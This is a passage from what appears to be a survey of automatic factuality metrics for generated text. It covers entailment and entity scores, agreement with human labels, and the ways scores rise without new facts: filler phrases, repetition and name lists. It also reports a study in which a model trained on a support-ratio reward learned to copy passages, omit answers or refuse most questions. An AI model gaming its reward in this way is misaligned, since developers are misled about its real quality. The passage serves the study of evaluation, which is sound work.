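| B | 2 | 60% | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 70% | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 50% | 0.4 |

On average, 80% of system A's sentences are true, 70% of B's and 60% of C's. Their average scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the score ranks the systems correctly, with a system-level correlation of 1. Across the six biographies, however, the correlation is −0.2, because each system's more accurate biography has the lower score. The bidirectional entailment score could produce this pattern if better systems wrote more like the reference overall, but each system's most accurate texts contained many true details that the reference lacked.

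The score is also bad at detecting errors. If a biography counts as unreliable when fewer than 65% of its sentences are true, the two unreliable biographies score 0.5 and 0.4, and the four reliable ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The AUC is 0.31, which is worse than guessing. Any cut-off that rejected C's worst biography would also reject A's best one, since both score 0.4.

### Two sets of labels for the same texts

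Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of score on single texts. They gave language models an opening sentence and scored what the models wrote next. For the one-way entailment ratio, they searched the relevant Wikipedia article for sentences similar to the continuation, once by shared words and once by meaning. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI judged whether this evidence entailed the continuation. They counted a neutral label as a failure. For named-entity error, they compared the continuation with the whole article.

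Three people checked 200 continuations against Wikipedia and labelled each one factual if they could find supporting evidence. Two were crowdworkers, and the third, whom the paper calls an "expert", was one of its authors. The table gives the Pearson correlations of the scores with the author's labels and with the majority label of the three.

| Labels | One-way entailment ratio | Named-entity error |
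|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 0.81 | −0.77 |
| Majority of three | 0.47 | −0.46 |

The correlations for named-entity error are negative because a lower error is better.

The author also voted in the majority, so the two sets of labels differ only where both crowdworkers disagreed with the author. If these disagreements were unrelated to the scores, both correlations should shrink by about the same factor. They do, from 0.81 to 0.47 (58% of the original value) and from 0.77 to 0.46 (60%). Assuming the two labels were equally common, a factor of that size means the crowdworkers outvoted the author on roughly 40 of the 200 continuations.

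It is hard to know whose labels were right. Checking facts against several passages is slow, and the author knew the task and spent more time on it. Careless labels would lower the correlation of even a perfect score. But the author belonged to the team that proposed the measures, and may have judged factuality by a standard close to the entailment model's. 0.47 seems safer to quote because two of the three people had no stake in the result, though agreement with careful readers probably lies between 0.47 and 0.81.

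Even the 0.47 correlation may overstate how well the measures track truth. The researchers picked continuations with varying scores, and if they deliberately included more extreme scores than usual, the correlations would be higher than in ordinary output. The annotators also judged whether Wikipedia supported a statement, not whether it was true. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would get a 0 from the annotators and score badly on both measures, which would count as agreement.

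The measures can correlate well with human judgement on such a sample and still give an unfair comparison between settings of a model. Lee and colleagues compared greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, with sampling at random from the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding improved both measures for every model. For the smallest, with 126 million parameters, named-entity error fell from 63.7% to 48.6% on factual openings and the entailment ratio rose from 0.9% to 8.4%. But the model's repetition rate (how often its text ends in a loop) rose from 0.58% to 59%.

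With greedy decoding, this small model even had a higher entailment ratio than a model 66 times its size that used random sampling (8.4% against 7.1%). Some of the improvement may be real, since random sampling can replace a correct name with a wrong one. But a text that repeats one supported sentence also makes few claims that could be wrong, and neither measure accounts for how little information it contains.

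### Early results on summaries

Before 2022, most tests of entailment scores used news summaries. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported material in 2,500 one-sentence summaries, written by four systems and by BBC journalists. The researchers then used BERT, trained on MNLI, to estimate the probability that each article entailed its summary. This probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.431 with the faithfulness labels and 0.264 with the factuality labels. Measures of similarity to the reference summary, including ROUGE, had correlations below 0.2 with both sets of labels, and a method based on question answering had a correlation of 0.044 with the faithfulness labels.

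Entailment was therefore the best of the measures, but it reflected whether the article supported a summary more closely than whether the summary was true. The model classified 32.8% of the journalists' own summaries as entailed by their articles, which ranked the journalists behind three of the four systems. Yet the researchers presumed, without checking, that the journalists' summaries were factual, while only 34.7% of even the best system's summaries were either faithful or confirmed as true.

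The score was still useful for improving faithfulness. When the researchers used entailment as a criterion in their best system, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% to 31.5%, and the share either faithful or true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. ROUGE-L fell from 31.3 to 28.9, so a developer relying only on ROUGE would have rejected the change.

Other studies from the period found weaker agreement with human judgement. *FEQA* (2020), which proposed a rival question-answering method, found no significant correlation between an entailment metric and faithfulness in most cases. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reported low correlations for every metric it tested. For entailment metrics, the correlations were about four times as high on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles as on the BBC data. The BBC summaries reword their articles more, which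 seems to make it harder to judge whether the articles support them. The results depend so much on the data and the model that no single correlation from these years represents entailment scores in general.

*TRUE* compared metrics with yes-or-no human judgements instead of calculating correlations. It converted the human labels in 11 datasets to yes or no, according to whether a given text supports everything in the output, and calculated each metric's AUC. The datasets included summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. On the nine datasets that *SummaC* had not used for training, an entailment model averaged 81.5 out of 100, almost the same as *SummaC* (81.4) and slightly better than a question-answering method (80.7). The next best metric averaged 72.2.

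Results varied a lot between datasets. The entailment model's AUC was 89.4 on one set of summaries but 72.7 on one set of dialogue responses. On another dialogue set, counting shared words did better than entailment (86.4 against 82.6). The three best methods also became less accurate when the supporting text was longer than about 200 tokens. Averaging the three methods' scores raised the overall AUC to 86.0, so they must have made partly different mistakes.

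The researchers examined 80 cases where all three methods disagreed with the human label and found that the label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 cases, only 10 labels were wrong. Scoring a metric against human labels can therefore count its correct judgements as errors, especially on difficult cases.

These results show that a strong entailment model could detect a good deal of unsupported text in 2022. They are weaker evidence about the bidirectional entailment score. The entailment model in *TRUE* had 11 billion parameters and was trained on ANLI, the dataset designed to fool strong models. A smaller version averaged 76.8. *TRUE* also tested entailment in only one direction, from the text meant to support the output to the output itself.

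### One benchmark, several answers

SummEval is a set of human ratings that researchers often use to test metrics. It covers 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency. A summary is consistent if the article supports what it says, so consistency is the closest of the four to factuality.

Katwe and colleagues compared these ratings with their entity index and several other scores. The entity index depends on the names in both the article and the reference. MiniCheck is a model trained to decide whether a document supports a sentence. All figures in the table are Spearman correlations.

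| Score | Average of all four ratings, 16 systems | Consistency, 16 systems | Consistency, single summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity index | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.058 |
| Relation index | 0.56 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Entities, relations and quantities combined | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.084 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | −0.10 | 0.139 |
| SummaC (simplified) | not reported | not reported | 0.134 |
| MiniCheck | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.380 |

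The entity index does well in the first column, but its highest correlation with any single rating was 0.62, for relevance, which measures whether a summary includes the important content. That makes sense for a score that rewards names shared with the reference. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, has nearly the same correlations, with 0.61 for relevance and 0.16 for consistency. Both scores seem to measure which content a summary includes much more than whether that content is accurate.

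The fall from 0.58 to 0.058 exaggerates the difference between ranking systems and ranking summaries, because the human rating also changes. When the human rating is consistency in both cases, the fall is from 0.15 to 0.058. The system-level figure of 0.15 is also very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.6 for 16 systems. Even MiniCheck's 0.41 in the first column wasn't statistically significant.

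The single-summary correlations are low partly because of a ceiling effect. According to *TRUE*, all three experts gave the top consistency rating to 81.6% of the summaries, or about 1,306 of the 1,600. People saw no difference in consistency between these summaries, but most automatic scores give them different values, and Spearman correlation treats those differences as errors. Suppose a score never ranked a worse summary above a better one but gave every summary a slightly different value. Its correlation would be at most

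$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - 0.816^3} \approx 0.68$$

The ceiling can't explain a correlation of 0.058, then, or why MiniCheck reached 0.38 on the same summaries. AUC is a better guide here because it only compares summaries with the top rating against those without it. If we treat all summaries below the top rating as equal, and assume that the score has no ties, the two statistics are related by

$$\rho \approx (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

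where $p$ is the share of summaries with the top rating. With $p = 0.816$, the entity index's correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The simplified SummaC comes to about 0.60 and MiniCheck to about 0.78.

The reported correlation of 0.134 for SummaC is surprisingly low. *TRUE* measured an AUC of 0.82 for the original method on the same benchmark, which by the same formula would be a correlation of about 0.43. Most of the gap probably comes from how Katwe and colleagues simplified the method. The original scores each sentence by the probability of entailment, but they used 1 minus the probability of contradiction, so an unsupported sentence that the model labels neutral scores almost as high as a supported one. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that comparing sentence pairs fails.

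Unlike the score in the invented example, MiniCheck is better at judging single summaries than at ranking these systems. Most of the 16 systems copy heavily from the article, and seven received a perfect average score of 1.0, so MiniCheck can't rank those seven against each other.

Katwe and colleagues therefore recommend MiniCheck for flagging unfaithful summaries and their combined score for choosing between systems. The second recommendation holds if systems are judged on all four ratings. For consistency alone, MiniCheck beat the combined score even at the system level (0.35 against 0.25), although with only 16 systems the difference could easily be chance. The relation index did best, which fits the earlier point that many errors connect the right names in the wrong way.

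### Metrics that disagree with each other

If the metrics all measured factuality well, they would mostly agree. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several metrics on human-labelled dialogue responses and answers to questions, and found weak or no correlation between most pairs.

One of the metrics was Critic, an entailment-based classifier trained on dialogue. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by weighted F1, was between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of dialogue responses from the Begin collection. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is. On two sets from another collection, HaluEval, Critic scored only 0.49 and 0.53, which the researchers describe as worse than random guessing. The Begin responses came from older language models and the HaluEval ones from ChatGPT, so Critic may have learned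 to recognise the errors of a particular kind of system.

GPT-4, prompted to classify the same responses, scored between 0.66 and 0.84. Its average of 0.74 was the highest of any metric, though the comparison is inexact because the researchers used a different statistic for metrics with graded scores. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) also found that language-model judges often correlated best with human judgement.

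Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues found two metrics that labelled every response in some of the Begin data as a hallucination. Most of those responses did contain hallucinations, so the two metrics were usually right and often agreed with more accurate ones, but their balanced accuracy would have been only 50%.

More recent summaries have also been difficult for specialised checkers. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) tested several methods on summaries of long documents. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the share of each summary that human annotators judged the document to support. All the summaries in LongEval came from older systems, while UniSumEval also includes summaries by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and other large language models.

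| Method | LongEval | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (entailment-based) | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| MiniCheck (version based on T5) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Every method did worse on UniSumEval, but the drop was far larger for the specialised checkers. Newer summarisers may not be the only cause, because the two datasets also cover different subjects, and LongEval's annotators judged clauses while UniSumEval's judged whole sentences. Still, a correlation measured on the output of 2020 models is weak evidence that a metric will work on current ones.

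The best method can depend on the form of the human labels, even when the summaries are the same. Zhong and Litman also converted the LongEval labels to yes or no, counting a summary as consistent only if it had no errors. With these labels, INFUSE, an entailment-based checker, had the highest AUC among the specialised checkers and language models (96.5), and GPT-4o had the lowest (84.4). With the graded labels, INFUSE had the lowest correlation in the same group (0.72), compared with 0.88 for GPT-4o. Most LongEval summaries contain errors, so the yes-or-no labels put slightly flawed and mostly false summaries in the same class. INFUSE was good at separating error-free summaries from the rest, while GPT-4o was better at judging how bad the rest were.

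### Radiologists' error counts

Chest X-ray reports offer a stricter test because specialists can count the errors and judge which ones matter to the patient. For each of the 50 cases in ReXVal, a widely used dataset, six radiologists compared a reference report with four candidate reports. They counted false findings, omissions, and mistakes about location, severity or change since an earlier scan, and marked each error as clinically significant or not.

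RadGraph F1 is the closest equivalent to an entity score in this field. Software extracts the anatomical structures, the observations and the relations between them from both reports, then measures the overlap.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) recalculated how well several metrics matched the number of significant errors in ReXVal, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares reports in pairs. For *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists counted errors in a new set of 624 reports, three for each of 208 cases. The table shows both sets of results. Positive values mean that higher-scoring reports had fewer significant errors. The ReXVal results are given as ranges because its four sets of candidate reports gave different values.

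| Metric | ReXVal | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 (entities and relations) | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.04 |
| CheXbert (list of 14 conditions) | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.07 |
| GREEN (language model that lists errors) | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.18 |

RadGraph F1 did reasonably well on ReXVal, but ROUGE-L, which extracts no entities, did about as well. On the new reports, neither score correlated with the errors to a statistically significant degree. CheXbert's correlation was small but statistically significant, and it was in the wrong direction.

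The origin of the reports may explain much of the fall. The ReXVal candidates were real reports from an archive, chosen because they scored highest on one metric or another. The new candidates were written by three systems that generate reports from X-ray images, and researchers normally use these metrics to score reports of that kind. The overall figures for the new reports also mix easy and difficult cases. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same case, the figure for BLEU, another measure of shared wording, rose from −0.03 to 0.15, while the figure for GREEN hardly changed, at 0.20.

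*ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with the ReXVal counts isn't enough to show that a metric is reliable in practice. Baharoon and colleagues reached a similar view and built a test of 30 cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank the candidates. RadGraph F1 ranked 5 of the 30 correctly and GREEN ranked 10. Their own metric, which uses GPT-5.2, ranked all 30 correctly, but they designed it and the test around the same principles, including that the importance of an error depends on the patient. For example, leaving out calcium deposits in the aorta hardly matters for a 75-year-old but could matter a great deal for a 25-year-old, and a count of matching entities treats the two omissions alike.

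On the new reports, the metrics were also much better at detecting omitted diseases than invented ones. For significant omissions, comparing reports on the same case, CheXbert's correlation was 0.50, even though its overall correlation was negative. For significant false findings, GREEN did best, but its correlation was only 0.08 and was not statistically significant.

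## Surface cues and scores that rise without new facts

A factuality score should change when the facts in a text change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Agreement with human judgement is an indirect test of this. If the false summaries in a dataset happen to share fewer words with their articles than the true ones, a program that only counts shared words will agree with the human labels quite well. A more direct test is to edit texts and see how the score changes.

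Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, distinguish sensitivity to real errors from robustness to edits that leave the facts alone, and point out that a metric can have the first without the second. They tested only sensitivity. They had a language model paraphrase reference answers to 100 questions and then add errors in four steps. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and then to 1781. One method split answers into claims and judged them with an NLI model. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of about −0.83 with the level of error, compared with −0.62 to −0.74 for six language models prompted to grade the whole answer.

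Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, tested whether metrics score a paraphrase that keeps a reference sentence's meaning above a near-copy that contains an error, as a good metric should. For a reference saying that trade had grown to more than $100 billion a year, the paraphrase had the number in words and the near-copy changed it to $814 billion. Chen and Eger's own metric averaged the entailment probabilities in both directions, a softer version of the bidirectional entailment score. It scored the paraphrase higher about 86% of the time, and 92% with errors of grammar, spelling and word order left out. Other metrics did so between 33% and 78% of the time.

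This is the best evidence for mutual entailment. Mutual entailment was especially good at detecting changed names, numbers and negations, and an entailment model trained on MNLI did as well as one trained on more varied data. But the sentences came from tests of machine translation, where the output should have exactly the same meaning as the reference. The test contained no true additions like G4, the sentence about Holt's daughters.

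### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six metrics that compare a summary with its source:

- SummaC-Conv, the second version of *SummaC*, which uses an entailment model.
- QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers.
- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained specially for evaluation.
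- GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate how well the source supports the summary.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included the number of word pairs shared by the summary and the source, the proportion of new words, the relative lengths of the two texts, and precision-source, which is the share of the summary's names found in the source.

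The researchers then used this network to sort new summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network labelled it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the network labelled it wrongly with more than the lowest level of confidence. The rest were medium. All six metrics had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and did worse on the hard ones. The scores of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply, while those of the newer metrics declined less on the medium summaries.

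The pattern suggests that the metrics use some of the same cues as the network, but there are other possible explanations. The hard summaries may contain subtler errors, and human annotators probably mislabeled more of them, because a mislabeled summary ends up in the hard group whenever the network is confidently right about it. Experiments that change one thing at a time give clearer evidence.

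### Corrections, rewording and filler

For the next test, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways that should preserve the facts, such as replacing words with synonyms, reordering sentences or simplifying them. They checked only some of the rewrites, so a few may contain new errors.

SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise when people corrected errors in the summaries, and QuestEval's showed no meaningful improvement. The other metrics responded to corrections, but some also reacted to harmless changes. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded with a negation but kept its meaning, for example by changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize" and adjusting the rest of the sentence. GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent at scoring corrected summaries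 higher while ignoring changes in wording.

Most of the metrics also gave an incorrect summary a higher score when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence from the source. In many cases, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. A high score for the added sentence may be justified, since the source supports it. But as in the earlier *SummaC* example, adding a supported sentence raises the average while the error remains.

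The researchers then looked for phrases that would raise scores without adding facts. They found word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's highest-scoring summaries and used them to build two phrases. One was the fragment "the document discusses". The other was a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document, worded slightly differently for each metric.

On their own, these phrases scored an average of more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. For these metrics, this gain was often larger than the gain from switching from a small model's summaries to those of a larger model such as GPT-4. The table shows one example for each metric. The researchers chose striking examples, so the increases are larger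 than average.

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last figure is almost exactly the average of the other two, which suggests that the software scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. If so, averaging explains much of the problem, and using the lowest sentence score instead would remove that part. MiniCheck's score in this example would then stay at 0.005 however many empty phrases followed the summary. Averaging doesn't fully explain the other two rows, where the combined text scored well above the average of its parts.

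GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed when the researchers added the phrases, but it tended to rely on prior knowledge instead of the article. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, along with one summary that repeated the claim and another that gave the true fact. GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

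So the effect was real but small. It is a mistake in a test of faithfulness, though not necessarily in a test of truth.

Prompted judges aren't always so steady. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found that many of the scores language models gave to peer reviews changed when the reviews were reworded without changing their content. The more reliable scores measured concrete features of a review instead of general impressions. Factuality is closer to a concrete feature, which may be why GPT-4o-mini did well.

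### Word overlap in ordinary outputs

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found a similar reliance on wording without inventing unusual texts. They tested five evaluators: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, including the largest, Bespoke-7B. The evaluators judged 11 collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Most of the claims came from language models.

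The researchers grouped the claims by the share of their word pairs that appeared in the document. In summarisation and long-form question answering, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed greatly from the document's. A system that copied most of a sentence and changed one detail could therefore score better than one that accurately explained the same passage in its own words. MNLI-trained models have a similar weakness on HANS, but in this study it also affected GPT-4-turbo and models trained specifically to check claims.

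Evaluators with similar overall accuracy often made different mistakes. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had almost the same balanced accuracy, but on 5 of 14 datasets (counting one collection as four), they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted about 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B's rates were nearly the reverse.

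The choice of evaluator can greatly change how reliable a system appears, even when the evaluators have about the same balanced accuracy. On one set of dialogue summaries, people found that 18.6% of the best system's claims were unsupported. The lowest error rate for any system was 6.3% according to GPT-4-turbo and 29.7% according to the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck. Requiring every claim in a summary to be supported would stop filler phrases from raising the score, but it made the estimates of error rates less accurate. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for single claims and up to 29.8 for whole summaries.

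Godbole and Jia also checked whether the evaluators' scores led to the same conclusions about pairs of systems as human judgments did. They counted a pair as wrong if the human judgments showed a statistically significant difference and the evaluator's scores did not, or the other way round. On average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-7B 20%. When the human judgments showed a significant difference, none of the evaluators scored the worse system significantly higher.

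On the dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo found significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs where human labels showed none. On a set of meeting summaries, Bespoke-7B missed all five real differences. An evaluator that makes such errors can still identify a much better system, but it is less useful for deciding whether a small improvement is real.

One remedy is to adjust the evaluator's cut-off using human labels from one system, then apply that cut-off to the others. On one set of answers to search questions, this reduced the average error in Bespoke-7B's estimates from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the error to 20.2 points. A cut-off that classifies claims well may therefore give poor estimates of how often a system makes mistakes.

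### The same tests on the two scores

Neither Ramprasad and Wallace nor Godbole and Jia tested the bidirectional entailment score or named-entity coverage. The metrics they tested compared an output with its source, while these two scores compare it with a reference. The findings about wording probably apply to the bidirectional score, since it also depends on an entailment model. The problem could be worse for this score because it needs two correct judgements. If a model wrongly rejected 20% of true paraphrases in each direction, and the mistakes were unrelated, the score would miss 36% of them.

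Comparing single sentences, as the bidirectional score does after splitting the reference, may cause further errors. Godbole and Jia tested Bespoke-7B on a set of claims from Wikipedia and found that it rejected 15.7% of supported claims when given whole documents, but 35.7% when the documents were split into sections of about 500 tokens, which are still much longer than single sentences.

Filler, by contrast, lowers this score. A sentence such as "This text discusses Mira Holt" doesn't entail any reference sentence, so it has no match, and adding it lowers the score from 1/4 to 1/5. Requiring entailment in both directions therefore protects against empty phrases, but it penalises true additions in the same way.

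It doesn't protect against repetition. G2, the sentence about Holt's degree, matches R2, and so does every further copy of it. If a text has $n$ sentences, $m$ of which have a match, adding $k$ copies of a matched sentence changes the score to

$$B = \frac{m + k}{n + k}$$

Adding four copies of G2 raises Holt's score from 1/4 to 5/8, and adding 26 instead raises it to 27/30, or 90%. The formula given earlier treats the generated sentences as a set, so strictly read, it would count identical sentences once. But removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because a system could reword G2 as "At Northwestern University, she studied chemistry" and get another match.

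Repetition doesn't affect coverage, but adding names can raise it. Putting the missing "Garvan-Olin Medal" on a line by itself raises coverage from 4/5 to 5/5, although the text still doesn't say that Holt won it. The table compares these changes, without counting a bare name or a list of names as a sentence.

| Version of the generated text | Bidirectional score | Named-entity coverage | True sentences |
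|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| "This text discusses Mira Holt" added | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Four more copies of G2 | 5/8 | 4/5 | 7/8 |
| "Garvan-Olin Medal" added | 1/4 | 5/5 | 3/4 |
| G2 alone, followed by the other four names | 1/1 | 5/5 | 1/1 |

Repeating G2 also raises the share of true sentences from 75% to 87.5%, even with perfect human labels. Any ratio that counts sentences has this problem unless it accounts for repeated content, so a better entailment model wouldn't solve it. The last version gets the maximum score on all three measures but conveys only one of the reference's five facts.

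A real system doesn't see the reference, so it can't know which sentences will match or which names to list, but it can guess. If its search results contained 40 names, including all five in the reference, it could get full coverage by listing all 40. This would be detectable because named-entity error, measured against the reference, would rise to 35/40.

### Are these texts too unnatural to matter?

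One objection is that nobody writes biographies like these. Ramprasad and Wallace consider a similar objection, that the metrics weren't designed for summaries like their altered ones, and answer that people present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary. That is a fair criticism of how people describe the metrics, but it doesn't show that the scores fail on ordinary text. How much the objection matters depends on how people use the score.

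A factuality score is least reliable when it is a training target, because training can make unnatural outputs common. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker judged the passages to support, a one-way entailment ratio measured against the source. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

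The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The last column shows how often the answers contained the expected short answers. The last two rows show attempts to stop the model from exploiting the reward, one by penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour and the other by penalising copied text.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Average words | Refusals | Expected answers |
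|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, nearly every sentence had support, but the model learned to copy short passages and leave out much of the answer. The penalties replaced this shortcut with others. With the penalty for copying, the model refused almost two thirds of the questions. A developer who looked only at the first column would have thought all three kinds of training had worked.

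Better rewards can avoid much of this. Pham and colleagues designed one that credits a sentence only if it is supported, is in the model's own words, and adds something not already in the question. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. All four models they trained this way copied less than before and gave more supported sentences of their own. Human annotators found 24.8% of one model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. A disadvantage is that the models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer.

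Other researchers have added similar safeguards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of supported claims raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised that preference rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes length to discourage redundant content and also rewards general quality.

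The relevance reward may not be enough to discourage true but irrelevant claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained a model with the same method and found that its total reward still rose with the number of such claims in a biography. They appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the low end of the range for models that wrote long answers. The model hadn't learned to exploit this incentive, perhaps because the researchers used only about a tenth of the original amount of training.

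Training on either of the two reference-based scores would probably also produce shortcuts. With the bidirectional score, a model might learn to write one or two predictable sentences, such as ones giving a person's nationality and occupation, and then stop or repeat them. Rewarding named-entity coverage would encourage it to mention as many names as possible. These are predictions from the formulas, not experimental results.

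The objection is stronger when a researcher compares systems that nobody has trained or adjusted to raise the score. Such systems rarely add needless lists of names, but they still differ in how much they copy and repeat. With greedy decoding, the small model that Lee and colleagues tested got better scores while often falling into loops. A developer who tries many prompts or settings and keeps the one with the highest score also selects for whatever raises it, even without training the model.

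Evaluators can also be less accurate for some systems than for others. On one set of news summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among small models by 7.3 percentage points, but the lowest among large models by only 0.8. Errors like these don't cancel out when researchers compare a small model with a large one.

Researchers can check a score for such problems before using it. *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether systems update a scientific paper consistently after a fact changes, first runs its metric on deliberately useless outputs, including an unchanged paper, an empty one and one with vague qualifications added. For generated biographies, the equivalent would be a single safe sentence, the same sentence repeated and a list of every name in the search results. If any of these scored higher than a real biography, a higher score for a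 new system would be poor evidence that its text was more factual.

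## Checking single claims instead of sentences and names

A sentence can mix true and false information, and a name on its own is neither true nor false. Most factuality evaluations now check atomic claims instead. A language model splits the text into short statements, software searches for evidence about each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

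This approach became standard with FActScore. Min and colleagues found that a sentence in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A system's FActScore is the share of claims in each response that a chosen source supports, averaged over the prompts the system answers. Min and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions.

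### Splitting the Mira Holt text

The bidirectional entailment score rejects "Mira Holt was born in Chicago" because R1 also gives the year, 1968. A claim-based check accepts it, since R1 supports the only claim in the sentence. The missing year lowers recall but not precision.

Splitting a sentence into claims also helps when the sentence adds unsupported detail. If a system wrote "Holt was born in Chicago in 1986", the whole sentence would fail. Checked as two claims, it would get a precision of 1/2, because the birthplace passes and the year fails. Merging sentences doesn't affect the score either, because the claims are the same wherever the sentences end.

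But the result now depends on how finely the model splits the text. G3, "Holt left Argonne National Laboratory in 1999", could count as one false claim, or as a true claim that she worked there and a false one that she left in 1999. The Holt text's precision against the world is 3/4 if G3 counts as one claim and 4/5 if it counts as two.

Splitting sentences into claims doesn't add evidence that the reference lacks, so G4, the sentence about Holt's daughters, still fails. FActScore reduces this problem by checking claims against Wikipedia, and most later checkers search the web.

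### FActScore with human and automatic labels

Min and colleagues first calculated the score by hand. Annotators corrected a model's list of facts for each biography, and others labelled the facts as supported, not supported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These scores count irrelevant facts as failures, and excluding those facts would raise ChatGPT's score to about 65%.

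An unsupported fact was not always false. Of 30 that the researchers examined from Perplexity AI, 7 were labeled unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Another 3 were annotation mistakes.

The automatic version's system-level scores came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but this agreement doesn't show that its labels on individual claims are reliable.

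### The checkers in use in 2026

Recent papers mostly compare new checkers with FActScore and a few successors:

- **SAFE** rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then runs several web searches.
- **VeriScore** extracts only claims that somebody could verify, which excludes opinions and advice, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.
- **FIRE** searches again only if it can't yet decide.
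- **VeriFastScore** searches once per sentence and uses a single trained model to extract and check the claims.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on FaStFact-Bench, a set of model answers with human-labelled claims. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. False support is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepted. Extraction F1 measures how well the checker's claims match those that people extracted. The number of searches is averaged over this dataset and one other.

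| Checker | Macro-F1 | False support | Extraction F1 | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
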